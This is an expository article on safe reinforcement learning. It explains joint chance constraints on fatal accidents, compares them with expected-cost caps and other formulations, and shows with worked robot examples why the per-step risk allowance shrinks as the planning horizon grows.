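# Limiting the Probability of Any Fatal Accident in Reinforcement Learning, and Why the Limit Tightens with the Planning Horizon

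## What a limit on the probability of any fatal accident says

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also restricts how the agent may behave, for example by limiting the probability that it has even one fatal accident during its whole period of operation. A fatal accident here is an irreversible one, such as a drone hitting a wall, a chemical plant exploding, or a robot falling off the bridge it was inspecting. Control engineers call this limit a *joint chance constraint*. It specifies both the permitted probability and the length of the period, and nobody can check a safety claim that gives only one of them.

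### The decision process and the failure state

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the *Markov decision process*. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with a *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The state therefore has to include everything that affects what happens next. For a robot on a bridge, it would include the robot's position, speed and battery charge, and perhaps the wind.

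A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it assigns a probability to every available action in each state. The policy and the transition probabilities together produce a *run*, a random sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$. Two runs of the same policy can differ, since wheels slip and gusts come when they come. $T$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the limit applies. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with a finite horizon of this kind and judge a policy by its expected total reward. For a run of $T$ actions that is

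$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The model represents the accident as a single *failure state* $f$, which the agent cannot leave whatever action it takes: $P(f \mid f,a)=1$ for every $a$. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, use such a state because the last state of a run then shows whether an accident happened at any time. They also distinguish accidents from violations that a system can undo. An office that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer day cools down again, but an airliner crash is permanent. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional learning algorithms assume a suitable policy can eventually take the agent from any state to any other. These algorithms therefore don't account for permanent failures.

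### The constraint as a formula

Write $\delta$ for the *accident limit*, the largest probability of an accident that the designer will accept over the whole horizon. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}\big(s_t = f \text{ for some } t \in \{1,\dots,T\}\big) \le \delta .$$

The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among all policies that enter the failure state within $T$ steps with probability at most $\delta$. The constraint is called "joint" because a single probability covers all the steps. An individual, or per-step, chance constraint covers only the next state, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) explains. Safe reinforcement learning often uses a different requirement, a cap on the average total of some cost.

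The literature has no settled notation for these limits. Some authors bound the probability of an accident from above, and others equivalently bound the probability of safety from below. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, use "mission" for what others call an episode or a trajectory.

| Source | Name | Requirement | States it covers |
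|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Gros | mission-wide chance constraint | P(safe) ≥ 1 − ε | 1 to N |
| Wachi and colleagues | joint chance constraint | P(unsafe) ≤ ξ | 0 to H |
| Chen and Paternain | (1 − δ)-safe policy | P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ | 0 to T |
| Schmid and colleagues | safety of α | P(safe) ≥ α | 0 to N |

Whether the count includes the starting state makes no difference as long as every run starts out safe.

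The formula does not reward a policy for keeping its risk strictly below $\delta$. If taking more risk increases reward, the best policy may use the whole allowance, and can do so in ways no designer wanted. Schmid and colleagues give a small example with one decision. Action A has cost 0 and always fails, while action B has cost 1 and succeeds half the time. The designer requires success in at least 25% of runs. Always taking B would give 50%, but the optimal policy chooses A or B with equal probability. This lowers the success rate to the required 25% and the average cost from 1 to 0.5, so the policy chooses certain failure in half of all runs because A has the lower cost. Schmid and colleagues object that nobody cares how much battery charge a crashed quadcopter saved, and they propose minimising the cost of safe runs only. The incentive does not arise in every task. A robot that earns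 reward for each metre it inspects loses future reward when it falls, whereas a robot that is penalised for each step and earns little reward may get a higher total by crashing early.

### Hazard, survival and the inspection robot

The probability in the constraint belongs to a whole run, but an accident happens at one particular step. The *hazard* connects the two. It is the probability of an accident at step $t$, given that none has happened before:

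$$h_t = \Pr_{\pi}(s_t = f \mid s_{t-1} \neq f).$$

Let $S_t$ be the *survival probability*, the chance of no accident up to and including step $t$. Every run starts safe, so $S_0 = 1$. To survive step $t$ the agent must first survive the $t-1$ steps before it and then avoid an accident at step $t$ itself, which gives $S_t = S_{t-1}(1-h_t)$. Applying this rule from the first step to the last yields

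$$S_T = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t),$$

and the joint chance constraint becomes $1 - S_T \le \delta$. The derivation does not assume that the steps are independent of each other, since each hazard is already conditional on survival so far. Medical statisticians use the same product to follow patients through time, as in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*. In continuous time their hazard is a rate; in discrete time, as *Survival prediction models* explains, it is a conditional probability and so lies between zero and one.

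A hazard is an average over all the places where a surviving agent might be:

$$h_t = \sum_{s \neq f} \Pr_{\pi}(s_{t-1}=s \mid s_{t-1}\neq f)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(f \mid s,a).$$

Suppose that at some step half of the surviving robots are on a level walkway, where they cannot fall, and half are on a wet ladder, where the chance of a fall is 0.0002. The hazard at that step is 0.0001. A policy can lower the hazard by climbing more carefully or by going to the ladder less often.

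Now take an inspection robot that goes out on missions of $T = 1{,}000$ steps, with an accident limit of $\delta = 0.01$. Its owner will accept the loss of one robot in a hundred missions. Suppose the hazard is 0.0001 at every step. One in ten thousand looks comfortable next to a limit of one in a hundred, but the probability of losing the robot on a mission is

$$1 - (1-0.0001)^{1000} = 1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095.$$

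That is about 9.5%, nearly ten times the limit. Over a thousand missions, the owner should expect to lose around 95 robots instead of the 10 the limit allows. The accumulated accident probability is 0.995% after 100 steps and passes 1% on the next step, with nine tenths of the mission left. The union bound, which adds up the thousand hazards, gives 10%, slightly more than the exact figure.

The limit $\delta$ does not account for how severe an accident is or when it happens. A robot that falls into an empty river and one that falls onto a passer-by each count as one accident, and a fall at step 2 counts as much as one at step 999, when the inspection is nearly finished. The limit also holds only for the environment used to compute the probability. This matters in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid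 robot and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on hardware. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some assumptions of their guarantees.

### Where the formulation came from

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, brought the idea into reinforcement learning in roughly its present form. They credit the underlying notion of risk to an earlier paper that Geibel published in 2001. Most research on risk in the field at that time dealt with the variance of the total reward or with its worst outcomes. Geibel and Wysotzki dealt with dangerous states. They mark out a set $\Phi$ of *error states*, in which the run ends, and define the risk of a policy from a starting state $x$ as the probability of ever reaching one:

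$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = \Pr\big(\text{some } x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x\big).$$

The policy must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its risk at or below a threshold $\omega$, which corresponds to $\delta$. Variance would have been a poor substitute for risk, because in their experiments a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible.

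They also explain why a designer should not just attach a large negative reward to the accident. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to measure an explosion that may kill people on the same scale. In practice, a large penalty will generally steer the best policy away from the explosion, but the designer does not learn how probable an explosion still is. A threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability in advance.

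Geibel and Wysotzki compute the risk by assigning error states a separate cost of 1, which the agent incurs at most once per run. A run's total cost is therefore 1 if it had an accident and 0 otherwise, so the average total over many runs equals the probability of an accident. This holds only if later costs count in full. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that discounting gives errors in the near future more weight and understates the true risk.

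Their general definition has no horizon, since it counts an error at any time. Their main application, a tank that feeds a distillation column, has a horizon of 16 time steps. The controller has to keep the tank's level within bounds at all 16 steps with at least a prescribed probability, while holding the outflow near an ideal rate. Lowering the permitted violation probability from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the average squared deviation from the ideal outflow from about 0.0076 to 0.02. When they also required two chemical concentrations to stay within bounds, the lowest risk their algorithm reached was 0.062, so it would have found no acceptable policy under a limit of 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki thought that including more information in the state, such as the inflow rates, would probably lower this risk.

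An agent that learns the risk in this way has to visit error states repeatedly, because it estimates the probability of an error from errors. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) lists car collisions, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies as examples of such errors outside a simulator.

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to avoid such events during learning too. They were concerned with industrial plants, and they call a transition from one state to the next *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold $\tau$. An action is fatal if it has any positive probability of leading to a fatal transition. They aim to avoid fatal transitions entirely. Later authors cite this paper alongside Geibel and Wysotzki's, but it in effect sets $\delta = 0$ for all time instead of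 capping a probability. This is possible in their simulated gas turbine because the turbine is deterministic. By the same standard, a robot on a windy bridge that faces some small hazard at every step, whatever it does, would have no safe action, so its designer has to use a limit above zero.

Hans and colleagues add a concept that the formula with $\delta$ lacks. They call a state *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee to avoid a fatal transition from there on. Arriving in such a state can still earn a high reward. In their turbine example, more fuel produces more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. By their equations, arriving at a fuel setting of 0.9 with a humming level of 4 earns a reward of about 2.7, more than twice the best policy's average. But the controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step, and two steps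 later the reward is below the fatal threshold of −1 whatever the controller does.

A finite horizon can count a run as safe even though an accident is already under way when the run ends. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, a run counts as safe if the inspection robot is sliding towards the edge at the end of step 1,000 and falls at step 1,001. To count that run as a loss, the designer has to treat the slide itself as entry into the failure state.

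## Choosing between a cap on expected cost and a cap on the probability of any accident

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits an average, not a probability. The designer gives each step a cost $c(s,a)$, often 1 if the step is unsafe in some way and 0 otherwise, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d .$$

This is the *expected-cost constraint*. A Markov decision process with such costs and limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*. The cost limit $d$ is an amount of cost per run, so it can be larger than 1. Many authors discount later costs, but the sums here are undiscounted.

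### Why the average became standard

Costs add up over the steps of a run exactly as rewards do. The expected future cost from a state is the cost of the present step plus the expected future cost from the next state, so an agent can learn it with the same algorithms it uses to learn expected reward. Wachi and colleagues point out that reward and cost can also be combined into one signal, $r - \lambda c$, whose expected total is the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected cost. Lagrangian methods train the agent on this signal as usual, but raise $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lower it when the average is below.

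If the transition probabilities are known, there is an even simpler route. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. These numbers are the policy's *occupancy measure*. The expected cost is

$$\sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

and the expected reward has the same form with $r$ in place of $c$. Both are linear in $x$, as are the equations that make $x$ consistent with the transition probabilities. The whole problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, call the expected-cost form mathematically convenient for this reason, but add that it does not directly control the probability of rare, high-cost runs.

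The expected-cost constraint is more widely used because it is more convenient. Wachi and colleagues list more than twenty works that use it and only four that use the joint chance constraint, one of which has public code. They also find that common software libraries mostly implement methods for limits on a run's total cost.

A 2019 benchmark from OpenAI reinforced the habit of capping expected cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's main way of stating safety requirements and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Like Geibel and Wysotzki, Ray and colleagues argued that a designer should set a separate limit on danger instead of penalising it in the reward. This argument supports constraints in general, including caps on the probability of an accident. They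 mention limits on probabilities and on worst outcomes as possible variants, but their experiments cap the expected cost.

### Equal averages and unequal risks

Suppose policy A has exactly one unsafe step in every run, while policy B has none in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 unsafe steps in the remaining run. Both average one unsafe step per run, so a cap on the average must allow both or reject both. But the probability of at least one unsafe step in a run is 1 under A and 0.01 under B. If a single unsafe step destroys the robot, the robot is lost in every run under A and in one run out of 100 under B.

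Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise the average for a different reason. It equates rare, severe events with frequent, mild ones, which can lead to riskier behaviour. They propose tracking the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps during training. They are concerned about policies like B, whose bad runs are very bad. Someone who fears a fatal accident should worry more about A, because the first unsafe step already does all the harm. The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm.

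The average does still limit the probability of any unsafe step. $N$ is at least 1 in every run that has an unsafe step and 0 in every other run. Averaging over runs gives

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N],$$

which is a case of *Markov's inequality*. Wachi and colleagues reach the same result through the union bound, since the probabilities that the individual steps are unsafe add up to $\mathbb{E}[N]$.

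A designer can therefore guarantee an accident probability of at most $\delta$ by setting $d = \delta$. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this for their robot experiments and note that the converse does not hold. A cap of $d = 1$ or more does not limit the probability, because policy A satisfies it.

How much is lost by setting $d = \delta$ depends on how unsafe steps cluster. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$ be the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any. Then

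$$\mathbb{E}[N] = m \,\Pr(N \ge 1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(N \ge 1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{m}.$$

For policy A, $m$ is 1 and the inequality holds with equality. For policy B, $m$ is 100. Under a cap of 0.01 on expected cost, a policy with bad runs like B's could have only one bad run in 10,000, whereas a limit of 0.01 on the probability of any accident would allow one in 100. The cap is a hundred times stricter than the designer intended, and the agent may give up reward to meet it.

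### When the two constraints are the same

If an accident ends the run and adds a cost of 1, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's work, the expected cost equals the probability of an accident. An expected-cost constraint with $d = \delta$ is then exactly the joint chance constraint.

Counting the failure only once also removes most of the mathematical difficulty. Lu and Yi describe chance constraints as generally nonconvex and dependent on the whole run. Their constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget, and an ordinary state does not show how much of the budget the agent has already used. With a permanent failure state $f$, the current state shows whether the accident has happened. The accident probability is then $\sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\,P(f \mid s,a)$, where $s$ ranges over the safe states. Like any other expected cost, it is linear in the occupancy measure $x_t$.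 If the run continues after an accident, a survival flag added to the state can record whether the accident has happened.

The charge has to fall on entering the failure state, not on being in it. The inspection robot with a hazard of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of falling. If the designer charges 1 for every step that the robot spends at the bottom of the bridge, the expected cost is

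$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.9999^{t}\right) \approx 48 .$$

That is about 500 times the accident probability. It also counts an early fall far more heavily than a late one, although each loses one robot.

So the important choice is what to count as a cost. In most applications, the designer assigns the cost to a *proxy*, such as touching an obstacle or being in a danger zone, rather than to the accident itself, which is rare and may never occur in training. A proxy cost recurs within a run, and one unit of it is not a disaster.

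A cap on a proxy can still limit accidents if the designer knows how dangerous each unit is. Suppose accidents happen only during unsafe steps, and each unsafe step has a probability of at most $q$ of causing one. By the union bound,

$$\Pr(\text{accident}) \le q\,\mathbb{E}[N] \le q\,d .$$

With $d = 25$, an accident limit of 0.01 requires $q \le 0.0004$. At $q = 0.0004$, policy A has an accident probability of 0.0004 and policy B one of about 0.00039. These probabilities are nearly equal, whereas they differed by a factor of 100 when each unsafe step was itself an accident. Expected cost is a good measure of risk in this case, and a limit on the probability of any unsafe step would rule out A for no benefit.

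The weak point is $q$, which has to hold wherever the trained agent takes its unsafe steps. An average over the danger zone is not enough, because if the reward is highest at the edge of the bridge, the agent has an incentive to take all its allowed unsafe steps there.

### Other constraints between the average and certainty

Designers can also apply a limit to each step separately, to every run, or to the worst runs. The survey by Wachi and colleagues sorts seven common formulations into those that limit expected values or probabilities and those that require a condition to hold with probability 1.

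A *per-step chance constraint* limits the probability that step $t$ is unsafe, separately for each $t$. Policy A has one unsafe step in every run, but if that step is equally likely to fall anywhere in a run of 1,000 steps, each step is unsafe with probability 0.001, so the policy satisfies a per-step limit of 0.001. If there is a permanent failure state, the probability of *being* in it at step $T$ includes every earlier accident, so a limit on that probability is the joint chance constraint. A limit on the probability of *entering* the state at each step is much weaker.

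Wachi and colleagues also prove relations between the formulations. One constraint can be transformed into another if some choice of thresholds makes both admit exactly the same policies. One constraint conservatively approximates another if every policy it admits also satisfies the other. A cap on the expected number of unsafe states conservatively approximates the joint chance constraint, by the same Markov bound as before.

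They also claim that any cap on total expected cost can be transformed into a set of caps on the expected cost of each step. The thresholds in their proof equal the policy's expected remaining budget, so they change with the policy. Fixed thresholds cannot reproduce the cap on the total. In a two-step task with a total cap of 1, the cap admits a policy that incurs a cost of 1 only at the first step and another that incurs it only at the second. Fixed thresholds that admit both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also admit a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2. A designer who must set the thresholds before training should therefore not treat the two forms as interchangeable.

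An *almost-sure constraint* requires the total cost to stay within a budget $b$ with probability 1. It is the strictest option when $b = 0$, because it then allows no unsafe step in any run, but with $b = 25$ it allows up to 25 unsafe steps in every run. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints usually achieve more safety and less reward.

*Conditional value-at-risk*, which is not among the seven formulations, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it is 1 for policy A and 100 for policy B, so it ranks them in the opposite order to the joint chance constraint. That ranking suits harms that become worse as they accumulate. Conditional value-at-risk adds nothing for a fatal accident that the designer counts once, as a cost of 1. If the accident probability $p$ is at most $\alpha$, all the accidents fall within the worst fraction and the conditional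 value-at-risk is $p/\alpha$. Capping it at $d < 1$ is then the same as limiting the accident probability to $\alpha d$.

The table applies each constraint to policies A and B over runs of 1,000 steps, assuming that every step is equally likely to be unsafe.

| Constraint | Requirement | Smallest threshold that admits A | Smallest threshold that admits B | Highest permitted probability of any unsafe step |
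|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[N] ≤ d | d = 1 | d = 1 | d if d < 1, otherwise 1 |
| Joint chance | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ | δ = 1 | δ = 0.01 | δ |
| Per-step chance | P(step t unsafe) ≤ ε for every t | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.001 | 1,000ε, up to 1 |
| Almost-sure | N ≤ b in every run | b = 1 | b = 100 | 0 if b < 1, otherwise 1 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, worst 1% | average N in those runs ≤ d | d = 1 | d = 100 | 0.01d if d < 1, otherwise 1 |

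Only the joint chance constraint admits B while rejecting A at any useful threshold.

### What the benchmark limits permit

In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit $d$ to 25, with episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent within the limit may therefore spend an average of up to 2.5% of its steps doing something unsafe. The software has no built-in limit because Ray and colleagues regard the threshold as the designer's choice.

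A policy that uses the whole allowance could be unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, or for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40. The probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode can therefore be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. To guarantee through Markov's inequality that this probability is at most 1%, the cap would have to be 0.01 expected unsafe steps per episode, which is 2,500 times lower.

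The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it enters a marked circle on the floor, touches a fragile object or a moving obstacle, or presses the wrong button. These costs were not meant to represent deaths, and the circles are not physical objects. Ray and colleagues say that practical robot safety inspired the tasks, but that the tasks do not simulate it exactly. Even so, the cap was hard to meet without losing reward. One Lagrangian method came close to meeting it across the 18 tasks, but earned only about a quarter of the reward that the same algorithm earned without a constraint.

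*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, reports results under the same cost limit of 25 and adds new proxies, including a robot's speed and the angle of a robotic finger joint. It divides each average cost by the limit, so any value up to 1 counts as compliance. In a task where a simple robot has to reach a series of goals, one method scores 0.91 and so complies with an average of about 23 units of cost per episode. Even a score of 0.00 could, after rounding, represent an average cost of up to 0.125, which is compatible with an unsafe step in one episode out of eight. These averages don't show how many episodes were free of unsafe steps.

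Some recent work reports that figure. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes experiments on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the cost limit set to 0. At that limit, the expected-cost and joint chance constraints coincide, because a count that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every run. The paper reports each method's safety probability next to its cost, marks methods below 50%, and considers only methods above that threshold for best reward. A 50% threshold may be reasonable for a benchmark of avoidable contacts, but if the accidents were fatal, it would allow up to half of the robots to be lost.

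### Where expected cost is the better choice

A cap on expected cost suits harms that are small, repeatable and reversible. An office that is too warm for one minute every day causes the same total discomfort as one that is too warm for 100 minutes once every 100 days, and the building's manager may reasonably treat them alike. Under the joint chance constraint, a day with one minute that is too warm would count as a complete failure.

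A cap on the probability of any violation would also remove the controller's reason to behave well after the first one. Further violations in the same run do not change the probability of "at least one", so the controller could let the office overheat for the rest of the day without using any more of its allowance. This does not matter after a fatal accident, since there is nothing left to protect. When the harm is reversible, the designer wants the agent to recover, and a cap on expected cost gives it a reason to, because every additional minute of overheating adds to the cost.

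Ray and colleagues give similar reasons for averaging when they compare training runs. They measure the *cost rate*, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps, because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened and because equal total costs typically carry equal risk. The second reason is the assumption that $q$ is constant, which holds better for scratches and near misses than for falls. They acknowledge that a steady training run can have the same rate as one that swings between very safe and very unsafe periods.

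They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further reductions don't make a system usefully safer. A few brushes against a padded wall per day may be such a point. Fatal accidents have no such point above zero, because halving their probability still halves the expected number of deaths. Setting an accident limit $\delta$ therefore means deciding how much risk to accept.

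A designer can use both kinds of cap at once. The constrained Markov decision process, as Ji and colleagues define it, allows several costs, each with its own limit. The inspection robot could have a limit of 0.01 on a cost that it incurs once, when it falls, and a limit of 25 on scrapes against the railing. Ray and colleagues instead combine all safety requirements into a single cost in their experiments. If falls and scrapes shared one limit of 25, the robot could fall on every mission and still comply.

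## Dividing the limit over the steps: why the allowance shrinks as the horizon grows

When a designer limits the probability of an accident over a whole run, the average risk the agent may take per step is roughly that limit divided by the number of steps, $T$. With a limit of 0.01 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the average step may carry a risk of about one in 100,000. If the run is ten times as long, the average step may carry only a tenth of that risk. Common methods are often stricter than this. Designers can avoid much of the extra strictness, but they still have to divide the limit by $T$.

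### The union bound and the per-step allowance

Let $E_t$ be the event that the accident happens at step $t$, and let $\mathbf{1}[E_t]$ equal 1 in runs where it does and 0 in all other runs. If at least one of the events happens, the sum of these indicators is at least 1. Therefore, in every run,

$$\mathbf{1}[E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[E_t].$$

Averaging over runs turns each indicator into a probability:

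$$\Pr(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(E_t).$$

This is the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality. It holds even when the events are not independent, as when a gust raises the danger for ten steps in a row.

If every $\Pr(E_t)$ is at most $\delta/T$, the sum over all $T$ steps is at most $\delta$, so the whole run meets the limit. This makes $\delta/T$ a safe *per-step allowance*. It also works as a limit on the hazard $h_t$. The agent can have an accident at step $t$ only if it has survived until then, so $\Pr(E_t) = S_{t-1}h_t$, which is never more than $h_t$.

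Since the union bound is only an inequality, the factor $1/T$ might seem to be an artefact of a crude method. An exact calculation shows that it isn't. If the hazard has the same value $h$ at every step, the accident probability is $1-(1-h)^T$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $h$ gives

$$h = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/T} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{T}.$$

The approximation holds for long runs because $(1-\delta)^{1/T}$ equals $e^{\ln(1-\delta)/T}$, and $e^{-x}$ is close to $1-x$ when $x$ is small. For $\delta = 0.01$, $-\ln(1-\delta)$ is 0.01005. Over 1,000 steps, the exact allowance per step is therefore 1.005 in 100,000, half a percent more than the 1.000 in 100,000 given by the union bound.

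The percentage difference depends on $\delta$ and hardly at all on the horizon. In long runs, the exact allowance is about 5% larger than $\delta/T$ when $\delta = 0.1$ and 39% larger when $\delta = 0.5$. A limit on fatal accidents is unlikely to be as high as 0.5, so $\delta/T$ is accurate enough for most purposes.

The table gives both allowances for $\delta = 0.01$. Its last column shows the accident probability of an agent whose hazard stays at one in 100,000 regardless of the run's length.

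| Horizon T | δ/T | Exact allowance for a constant hazard | Accident probability at a hazard of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.995% |
| 10,000 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁷ | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.000 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.005 × 10⁻¹¹ | practically 100% |

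A robot that makes ten decisions per second completes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, a million in about 28 hours and a billion in a little over three years. A one-in-100,000 chance of falling at each step is therefore acceptable for a two-minute inspection, but the same robot will almost certainly fall if it runs for 28 hours.

The number of steps also depends on how long each step lasts. A robot that makes twenty decisions per second instead of ten has twice as many steps in its horizon and half the allowance per step. But if the danger comes from gusts that arrive a few times per hour, each shorter step also has half the hazard, so the limit is no harder to meet unless the robot also operates for longer.

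### Conservatism that a designer can avoid

A method is *conservative* if its policies have a lower accident probability than the limit permits. For a constant hazard and a limit of 0.01, the union bound makes a method only very slightly conservative. It can make a method much more conservative if the events in the sum overlap, because the sum then counts the same accident several times.

A permanent failure state rules out such overlaps, but many control models do not have one. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) plans a vehicle's path using a linear model with random disturbances. In such a model, a predicted path can pass through a wall and continue on the other side. The method limits the probability of being in a forbidden place at each step so that these probabilities add up to no more than the joint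 limit, which is enough to satisfy the joint limit by Boole's inequality.

A cap on expected cost is too strict when unsafe steps cluster, because it counts the same crash more than once. If every path that enters a wall stays inside it for 20 steps, a policy whose per-step probabilities of being in the wall sum to 0.01 has a crash probability of 0.0005. Smaller time steps make the overcounting worse because the same time in the wall covers more steps. The designer can prevent this by using a failure state or a survival flag to count only the entry.

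Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, reduce the overlap in another way. They split the noise into independent components and require each one to stay within its own interval. Because the components are independent, the probability that all of them do so is the product of the individual probabilities. The designer then divides the risk among the noise components instead of among the constraints, which may be far more numerous. In two control examples, Li and colleagues found their method less conservative than the one based on Boole's inequality. At a limit of 0.01, multiplying instead of adding would by itself increase each allowance by only about half a percent, so any large improvement must have another source, such as having fewer noise components than constraints. The method is still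 somewhat conservative, because a path can satisfy all the constraints even when one noise component leaves its interval.

Dividing the limit equally adds further conservatism when some steps are more dangerous than others. Suppose the inspection robot spends 900 steps on a level walkway, where it cannot fall, and 100 on a ladder. Dividing a limit of 0.01 equally allows each step an accident probability of one in 100,000. The walkway shares go unused, so the accident probability for the whole mission is at most about 0.001. If the designer gave the entire limit to the ladder, the robot could take ten times as much risk on each ladder step and still comply.

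Barbosa and Löfberg report that fixed divisions often lead to conservative solutions, and they let the planner choose the shares together with the controls, which is called *risk allocation*. An equal division is simpler, and Koh, Bang and Han (2026) use one for this reason in *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds*. Their approximation of a nonlinear system is valid only near a reference path, so they limit the probability of ever straying too far from it and give each of the $N$ steps $1/N$ of that limit. They acknowledge that this is more conservative than an optimised division, but it saves $N$ decision variables and keeps the optimisation problem convex.

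None of these improvements changes how the allowance depends on the horizon. A robot that climbs the ladder for 1,000 steps instead of 100 can take only a tenth as much risk on each step, even if its designer divides the limit in the best possible way.

### The longest run that can meet the limit

The allowance shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, but the hazard of a real machine may have a floor. Suppose that every available action, in every state, has an accident probability of at least $h_{\min}$. Then any policy has an accident probability of at least $1-(1-h_{\min})^T$ over $T$ steps. A policy can meet the limit only if

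$$T \le \frac{\ln(1-\delta)}{\ln(1-h_{\min})} \approx \frac{\delta}{h_{\min}} .$$

If the lowest achievable hazard is one in a million per step, a limit of 0.01 can be met for at most 10,050 steps, which is less than 17 minutes at ten decisions per second.

More training cannot extend this time. If the mission is longer, a solver given the transition probabilities will report that no policy satisfies the constraint, and a Lagrangian method will raise the penalty on accidents indefinitely. The designer has to make the machine safer, shorten the mission or accept a higher limit. With $\delta = 0.1$, the same machine could run for about 105,000 steps.

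If the robot can stop somewhere safe, where the hazard is zero, the limit restricts the number of dangerous steps instead of the length of the run. Under a limit of 0.01, a robot with a hazard of 0.0001 per step on the bridge can spend 100 steps there. It must then wait somewhere safe for the other 900 steps of its mission, leaving most of the bridge uninspected. If the robot has nowhere safe to stop and its hazard never falls below some fixed positive value, no limit below 1 can hold if it runs forever.

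### Capping an average when the dynamics are unknown

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it cannot calculate its hazard at each step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows how such an agent can meet a joint chance constraint by keeping an average low enough. The constraint covers steps 0 to $T$ and refers to a set of safe states $\mathcal{S}_0$. The agent may leave and re-enter this set because the model has no permanent failure state.

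The average in question is the expected share of the run that the agent spends outside the safe set:

$$\bar{u}_T = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Pr(s_t \notin \mathcal{S}_0).$$

Paternain and colleagues prove that a policy meets the joint constraint if

$$\bar{u}_T \le \frac{\delta}{T+1}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $T+1$ gives a limit of $\delta$ on the expected number of unsafe steps per run. An agent can learn to meet this limit with standard methods, and the union bound ensures that doing so satisfies the joint constraint.

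The cap applies to the average over the $T+1$ steps, so the agent does not have to divide the allowance equally among them. It may take no risk on the walkway and use the whole allowance on the ladder. But every step of an excursion adds to the average, which brings back the overlap problem.

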